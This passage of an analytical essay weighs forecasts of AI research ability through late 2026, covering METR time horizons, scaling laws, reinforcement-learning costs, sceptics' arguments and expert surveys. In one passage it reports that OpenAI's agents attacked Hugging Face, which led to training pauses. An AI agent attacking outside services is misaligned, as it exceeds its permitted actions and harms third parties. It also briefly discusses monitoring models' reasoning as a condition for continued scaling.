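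Extending the same line to longer tasks gives a success rate of 24% at eight to 16 hours, about the same as the agents achieved on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. By that measure, the horizon doubled twice in seven months, which is roughly METR's rate. The calculation is crude, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But if the horizon on real work is shorter than on METR's tasks by a constant factor, it will reach each projected length later by a fixed amount of time, and the trend still holds. Going from two hours to a working week takes about four doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate.

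Other estimates of the gap vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing quickly. For software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it estimates a horizon about 20 times longer than METR's. Multiplying the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026 by 20 gives 320 hours, so AI may already be able to do such tasks when they take more than a working month.

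### Is a research project just a long task?

METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that doesn't split easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Debugging a complex system comes closer, because each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. But METR's original tasks all have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the work as a whole.

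METR's November update tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is a small piece of original research, and it takes an expert far less time than a doctorate. If AI can complete week-long programming tasks but fails at this, length cannot be the only thing that makes research hard for it.

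AI Productivity reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that a month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller pieces, many of which agents can do in parallel. If someone divides up the work well, a system could then complete a large project even if its time horizon is much shorter than the project. She expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, but warned that at that length "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down".

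Cotra has also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, she noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and METR's November measurement suggests she was right.

A doctorate is harder to divide into parts than a software project, because the later parts depend on what the earlier ones find, and the researcher has to notice when the original question was the wrong one. People still do most of this work at OpenAI, where researchers told the company that the main ideas behind its latest models came largely from humans. One pre-training specialist said he was better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure this would last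 long.

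## Whether scaling will run into limits

Projections from METR's time horizons assume that progress will continue at its recent pace or speed up. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons, which lead to different conclusions. Shortages of chips, electricity, text, money or new ideas would delay AI that can do the work of researchers, as would deliberate pauses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, suggests that AI will get very good at answering questions without learning to find good ones.

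### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and training. Developers judge its effect in pre-training by a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

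The best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *A* and *B* set how much loss comes from a finite model and finite data, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly those two parts shrink as *N* and *D* grow. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable.

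DeepMind's estimates were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Other researchers have disputed the exact values, but these estimates are good enough for an example. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
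| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 0.062 |

The scaling law itself implies diminishing returns. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the remaining avoidable loss, so the second increase removes half as much as the first and takes 100 times as much compute. But the law can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss, and a small drop in loss can come with a large change in ability.

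#### Did pre-training stop working?

In 2025, many people thought that more pre-training was no longer worthwhile. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer in October of that year, recounts that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment and that GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. The article attributes the drop to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Earlier GPT releases had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another increase of that size would have used around half of OpenAI's processors for three months.

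OpenAI's figures from November 2026 support that explanation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the loss (also called log-perplexity) of its base models. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. This means that the average (geometric mean) probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. On these lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

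The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI economics, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which happened around GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made 2026 look more exceptional than it was. The test set also comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could score better without improving much at anything else.

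Even so, pre-training clearly still works. It is harder to tell whether returns are still diminishing. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, because without it nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company is getting more from each unit of compute or just using a lot more. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

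According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki also said that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and more than three years at the earlier one.

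Nobody knows the value of *E* for OpenAI's test set. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it approaches that floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger improvement in ability. He may be right, but the theory is hard to test because a slowdown would fit both the optimists' view that the models are close to the floor and the sceptics' view that scaling has run out.

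### Chips, power and money

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much compute as training those of 2025. The hardware for training one would cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, and would need several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch found no single compelling reason why growth must stop before 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power.

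Money has been less of a constraint than sceptics expected. Epoch calculated that AI companies could justify the spending needed for scaling if their revenue kept tripling each year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* begins its account of the year with an explosion in AI revenue.

Training compute can't keep growing at its present rate far beyond 2030. By Epoch's figures, a leading training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of all the leading AI chips installed. The total capacity of those chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute used in training runs. If both trends continued, a single run's share would roughly double each year and reach 100% between 2030 and 2032. Companies would reach the limit sooner in practice, because they also need chips to serve customers and test ideas. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as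 the supply of chips, unless companies trained for longer or used the chips more efficiently.

This argument does little to undermine forecasts for 2027 to 2029, but it matters much more for forecasts that assume AI needs another decade of scaling. If AI can't match PhD researchers by the early 2030s, scaling, one of the main causes of past progress, will probably contribute less from then on.

### Running out of text

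In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Under the scaling law, a shortage of data could limit progress even if models keep growing. If the first model in the table were infinitely large but still trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, its loss would be 1.853. The second model, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, has a lower loss.

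The two main substitutes for human text are other kinds of data, such as images and video, and synthetic data, which models generate. In mathematics, for example, a model attempts a problem many times, a program identifies the correct solutions, and developers train the next model on those, so more computing power can produce more training data. Epoch thinks human text might run out by 2030 but that these substitutes can make up the shortfall.

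The amount of text also seems to matter less than its quality. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews many leading AI researchers, describes a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering out bad text and making better synthetic text. AI companies keep their own datasets private, so the relative contributions of data and design could be different for their models.

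Models still improved rapidly in 2026, so a shortage of text seems unlikely to halt progress overall. But synthetic data is most reliable when a program can check the answers. Developers can produce millions of correct proofs this way, but not millions of sound economic theories. The shortage of human text could therefore widen the gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and in fields where answers are hard to check.

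### The cost of reinforcement learning

Ord's main argument is that models get much less feedback per token in the stages after pre-training. During pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, an agent may produce tens of thousands of tokens before a scoring program marks the whole attempt right or wrong. That mark contains at most one bit of information, and much less if the outcome was predictable. If an agent succeeds on 1% of its attempts, the average mark provides only 0.08 bits. Longer tasks use more computing power per mark, so training becomes less efficient as the tasks become more like research projects. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same problem in October 2025 when he compared reinforcement learning to sucking supervision through a straw.

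Ord also examined the charts that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. The same improvement on a mathematics competition took about 100 times as much reasoning per answer or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the training budget, a company can increase it fiftyfold and still have half the budget left. After that, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget. Longer reasoning, by contrast, adds to what the user pays for every answer. Ord has argued that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people do.

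In early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Dario Amodei that there was no public scaling law for reinforcement learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei replied that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017, which he calls the "big blob of compute". Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* describes this as the view that a few inputs matter most, including computing power, the amount and quality of data, and the length of training.

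Epoch responds that more reinforcement learning does keep improving reasoning models, and that developers can use the models' reasoning as training data, so some of the money spent on long reasoning also helps build the next model. The price of a given level of ability also tends to fall. If it falls by 90% a year, a project that needs $10,000 of computing today will need $100 worth in two years. In that case, the problem Ord describes would delay the widespread use of AI researchers by a year or two but would not delay the first one much.

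The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the optimists. METR's time horizons grew faster than before, although some forecasters had expected them to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. 80,000 Hours concluded that inference scaling (longer reasoning on each answer) had been less important than people believed. If so, less of the recent progress depends on spending more each time a model is used. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, while OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes proof. That is cheap for a famous result, but no university could spend as much on every doctoral project. Ord could still be right about the coming years, because the slowdown he predicts would start only once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, and companies don't publish that share.

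### Can a language model learn enough?

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. For example, he said in 2022 that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this within a year, but LeCun may still be right that text is a poor way to learn the skills needed to run a laboratory.

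LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. But OpenAI's agents produced far more than 10,000 tokens in their work on Navier–Stokes and still found a proof. The formula fails because agents can recover from most errors if they have a way to catch them, and OpenAI's agents could compare their work and use Lean. In the shadow evaluations, agents had no reliable way to catch mistakes and followed a bad approach for days, much as LeCun would expect.

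As of autumn 2026, LeCun had not changed his mind about language models. They may never match people at everything, but his argument is no longer a good reason to think they can't make original research contributions, because they have already made some in mathematics and theoretical physics.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that much of the recent progress probably came from adding symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify answers, and that scaling deserved less of the credit. The tools clearly help, as Lean's role in the major proofs shows. But OpenAI's loss figures, which measure base models without tools, also improved sharply in 2026. Whether Marcus is right matters less for the forecast than for the debate about scaling, since companies can keep adding tools.

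#### Learning on the job

Patel was one of the best-known sceptics in 2025. In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than 100 hours trying to build language-model tools for his own production work. He concluded that it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models because they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. A new employee makes mistakes, gets feedback and is far more useful after six months. A language model can use information in its current context, but its weights usually stay the same from one task to the next. Karpathy made the same criticism that October.

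In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for large numbers of training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that there would be little point in teaching these skills in advance if a system that learned like a person were close.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that what a model learns from its context falls between human short-term and long-term memory, and that skills trained on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Mowshowitz mostly agrees but thinks the skills work less well on those other tasks. The missing ability matters a lot for a doctorate, because much of what a student learns about a project comes from failed experiments.

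#### Patel changes his mind

By November 2026, Patel no longer thought this weakness would hold AI back for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and that he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months.

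He still thinks that models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But he now argues that AI research doesn't need the missing ability, because it resembles the parts of mathematics at which AI already excels. A mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better, which it can measure. AI could therefore automate AI research first, then use the resulting progress to overcome its weaknesses, including its failure to learn on the job.

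Cindy Wu objected on X that finding a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that the loss on unseen text is already such a measure, and that researchers can think of others, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. The loss is a good measure of pre-training, but it doesn't show a company how to teach a model to learn from six months of work. Developers would first need a good test of that ability. Models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, so Wu's objection remains strong. Even with a good test, an AI would have to choose which ideas deserve a large, expensive experiment.

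Patel's change of view is still significant, because he accepts the sceptics' description of current models and disagrees only about what it implies. He now thinks the lack of continual learning is a temporary limitation that AI research will remove. Nobody has yet demonstrated this, so he is relying heavily on the comparison with mathematics.

### Answering questions and asking them

In a March 2025 essay, Thomas Wolf compared language models to excellent students, who learn to give the answers their teachers expect. Scientists who make breakthroughs often ask a question that nobody has thought of or doubt something that everyone believes. Exams with known answers can't measure this ability, and training a model to score well on them may not teach it. Wolf expected such training to produce a very useful assistant, but not one that could make breakthroughs like Einstein's.

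Events since then fit his argument fairly well. People posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and models that had to suggest their own ideas mostly stayed close to published work. Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask original questions. This is good evidence that original contributions don't always require original questions. But it only shows how much a system can achieve by answering questions, so it doesn't refute Wolf's distinction between answering them and asking them.

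AI's difficulty in choosing good research questions may not be permanent. In 2025, Epoch listed proving a substantive new theorem without help as a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement, and AI proved one about a year later. But proofs can be checked reliably, and nobody has a program that can recognise a good question. Developers might train models on scientists' judgements instead, though it can take years to learn whether a question was a good one. Of the sceptical arguments, Wolf's has weakened the least since 2025. If he is right, AI will continue to make original contributions to problems that people set, while people will still have to decide which questions are worth asking.

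### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that research productivity is falling. They treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the mid-2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

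The chip figures suggest how strong the effect might be in AI. They cover about 21 doublings, so each made the next around 15% harder. If each generation of AI models also made the next 15% harder to develop, AI would have to speed up research by more than 15% per generation for progress to accelerate. That seems achievable given METR's estimate for Anthropic. But AI research may be using up its easy ideas faster than the chip industry did. Bloom and colleagues' method also counts only people, whereas AI companies need computing power for experiments too. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months.

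Pachocki doubts the easy ideas are gone. According to The Free Press Journal, he says simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and AI could find an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Patel cites the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an example. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it in 2015 instead of 2017, because its main ingredient was already known.

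These examples are less persuasive than they sound, since a successful idea always looks more obvious afterwards. Researchers in 2015 had many other ingredients to try, most of which led nowhere. OpenAI attributes its progress in 2026 to sustained investment in research and compute. Bloom and colleagues would predict this too, because they argue that steady progress takes more and more effort. But that effort can now grow faster. The chip industry took four decades to increase its research workforce 18-fold, while OpenAI's use of agents per researcher nearly doubled between August and November.

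Bloom and colleagues' finding still looks sound, but on its own it is a reason to expect progress to be expensive rather than slow, except in fields where research has to wait for experiments.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after further incidents.

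These pauses seem to have had little effect on the pace of progress. By early December, thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. A two-week pause pushes a forecast date back by at most two weeks, and by less if researchers use the time to prepare the next experiment.

Pachocki has proposed a delay that could last much longer, in which AI companies would agree not to go beyond a certain level of ability, judged partly by loss, until they can monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for going further would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly safety research succeeded. He expects AI to help with that research too, but probably not enough for it to keep up with pre-training.

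PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's proposal does not yet include a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. A limit on perplexity alone would also let companies keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

A pause by one company or country would achieve less if its competitors carried on. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence safe is likely to require a global treaty. Such a treaty could delay AI systems that can do research by years even if every technical trend continued, and scaling laws and time horizons give no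 indication of whether governments will sign one.

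## Surveys, forecasting panels and dated predictions

In October 2023, thousands of AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at everything. Those asked about every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave the same chance by 2116. Expert timelines for human-level AI therefore depend heavily on which question the experts answered. Short-term forecasts are a better test of forecasters because many can now be checked against what happened. Most of those from panels and tournaments were too cautious.

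### Surveys of AI researchers

Both dates come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the third of four surveys that Katja Grace has led for the Berkeley research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

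Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Possibly it is because respondents asked about occupations had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated before answering, which may have reminded them of the hardest cases.

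| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years closer in about two and a half years. The latest survey came out in September 2026, but respondents had answered it 21 months earlier, before any of AI's major results in mathematics.

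According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team emailed 19,874 researchers for that edition and 10% replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 21% response rate for the 2016 survey. A low rate is a problem only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate the survey. But the latest edition probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

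The 2023 survey also asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six included writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, which respondents did not give an even chance until after the mid-2030s. AI has already proved publishable theorems, and if the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs stand, it has helped to solve Millennium problems too. Its machine-learning papers have a more mixed record.

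### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, instead surveys the same people repeatedly and includes questions that will soon have an answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced its panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of very accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics.

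In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Under the institute's demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

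Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date would be around 2057. This is not a forecast of when AI will do original research, because an AI could make important discoveries in mathematics decades before it can do almost every office job better than a top professional.

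The panel's short-range forecasts have been too low. Members predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR announced that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR later estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate. This suggests eight to ten hours at 80%, if the ratio between the two figures is about the same as it was for Mythos Preview, so AI may already have passed the eight-hour mark.

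The panel also underestimated progress on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five of 15 problems, so it is weak evidence of a general bias.

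In the institute's earlier tournament, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, spent four months of 2022 making predictions and trying to persuade one another, according to Rose Hadshar. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several systems got a perfect score a year later.

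Forecasters usually score such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84. Both scores are far worse than 0.25, which a forecast of 50% always receives.

On most questions, experts and superforecasters give similar answers. In the panel's first four surveys, the experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups differed. On AGI and time horizons in 2026, the superforecasters gave the earlier dates.

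### Betting on the Millennium problems

In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Assistance would count as substantial if five specialist mathematicians judged the AI's contribution original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. The median estimate for 2030 was about 20% in both groups, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

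Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He put 2027 close to zero because a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, which takes at least two years. His figure for 2030 was twice the median, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland considered whether the head of an AI company was exaggerating, and gave Hassabis more credit than most of the panel apparently did.

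OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a year after the survey, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. The answer for 2027 will be "no" because Clay can't accept either proof in time. Forecasters who gave 2027 almost no chance will score very well, even if they did not foresee AI producing the proofs so soon. The answer for 2030 will probably be "yes", though Clay took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. The Navier–Stokes proof also depends on an outside force, and Scientific American expects some mathematicians to call this a loophole.

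Forecasters remained doubtful until shortly before the proofs appeared. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander. He counts this as a forecasting failure, which is fair if a verified proof counts as a solution without the Clay Mathematics Institute's approval.

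The public forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires that the AI was "operating independently" and that a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, but only 17 people had taken part. The Riemann proof probably won't qualify, because Levent Alpöge chose the approach, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might if a journal accepts it. On the site's much more popular question about the first general AI system, the median moved from around 2050 in early 2022 to the early 2030s by 2023, and has changed much less since.

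### What AI researchers expect of their own field

Interviews reveal more of people's reasoning, but usually cover far fewer people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 were current or former staff of leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

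Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, in which models get very good at programming, then help with AI research and eventually do it on their own. Four measured progress by the length of task an AI could manage, from one or two hours at the time to research projects of more than 40 hours. Astra reached about that length a year later, though only on software tasks.

The interviewees disagreed about whether automated research would lead to explosive growth, with the academics more doubtful than the company researchers. The sample is too small and too unusual to show how common either view is, since ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or recommendations and seven were chosen because they had published on the subject.

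### Scoring named predictions

The table below applies the same rule to optimists and sceptics. A prediction is met if the event happened by the due date and missed otherwise. A prediction that something won't happen is missed as soon as it happens, but can be met only when its date arrives. A claim that something "could" or "might" happen, or is "plausible", gets no score, because no outcome would contradict it. A company's statement that it has met a target isn't enough to count a prediction as met.

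| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Mira Murati, June 2024 | PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks within a couple of years | Mid-2026 | Met, in science examinations and some research tasks set by others |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | It is plausible that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | 2027 | No score |
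| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | None | No score |
| Gary Marcus, December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten hard tasks, including Nobel-calibre discoveries | End of 2027 | Open |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AGI will not arrive this year | End of 2025 | Met |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2025 | DeepMind might be 18 months from solving a Millennium problem | Mid-2026 | No score; OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026 |
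| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Yann LeCun, March 2025 | Scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI within two years | March 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights | End of 2026 | Met |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | About 2035 | Open |
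| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | September 2026 | Unconfirmed; only OpenAI has measured it |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will be able to make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond | 2028 | Met about two years early |

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his claim in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. Amodei's claim comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, which defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, a system that meets this definition must exist within a few months. Current systems meet parts of it in mathematics, but there is no good evidence that they meet it in biology or most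 other fields.

Most of the successful predictions were easy to meet. Murati limited hers to specific tasks, and even a very small insight can count as novel. OpenAI's forecast of more significant discoveries is the most interesting, because the company had good reason to sound optimistic and still did not expect them before 2028.

Only one of the sceptics' predictions in the table has been settled, partly because most of them have distant dates. LeCun also said in March 2025 that a language model might feel like having a PhD at your side but would not be able to invent solutions to new problems. He gave no date, so this prediction isn't in the table, but the proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it. He could reply that those systems also relied on Lean and thousands of agents working together, so scaling up a language model was not enough.

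Famous predictions are not a representative sample of forecasts, because bold claims get attention whether or not the person making them is a good forecaster. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is an anonymous site that grades the "loudest" claims. By September, it had settled five and marked four of them as misses, including Musk's.

### Why the forecasts disagree

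#### Different events

Much of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different things. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast 2050 for a much more demanding standard, so both answers could be reasonable.

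Narrower predictions can also be hard to judge. One forecaster predicted that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch (*Hurtling through 2026*). By the summer, agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people argued that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers. The forecaster marked the prediction as ambiguous as a result.

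#### Interests and inside information

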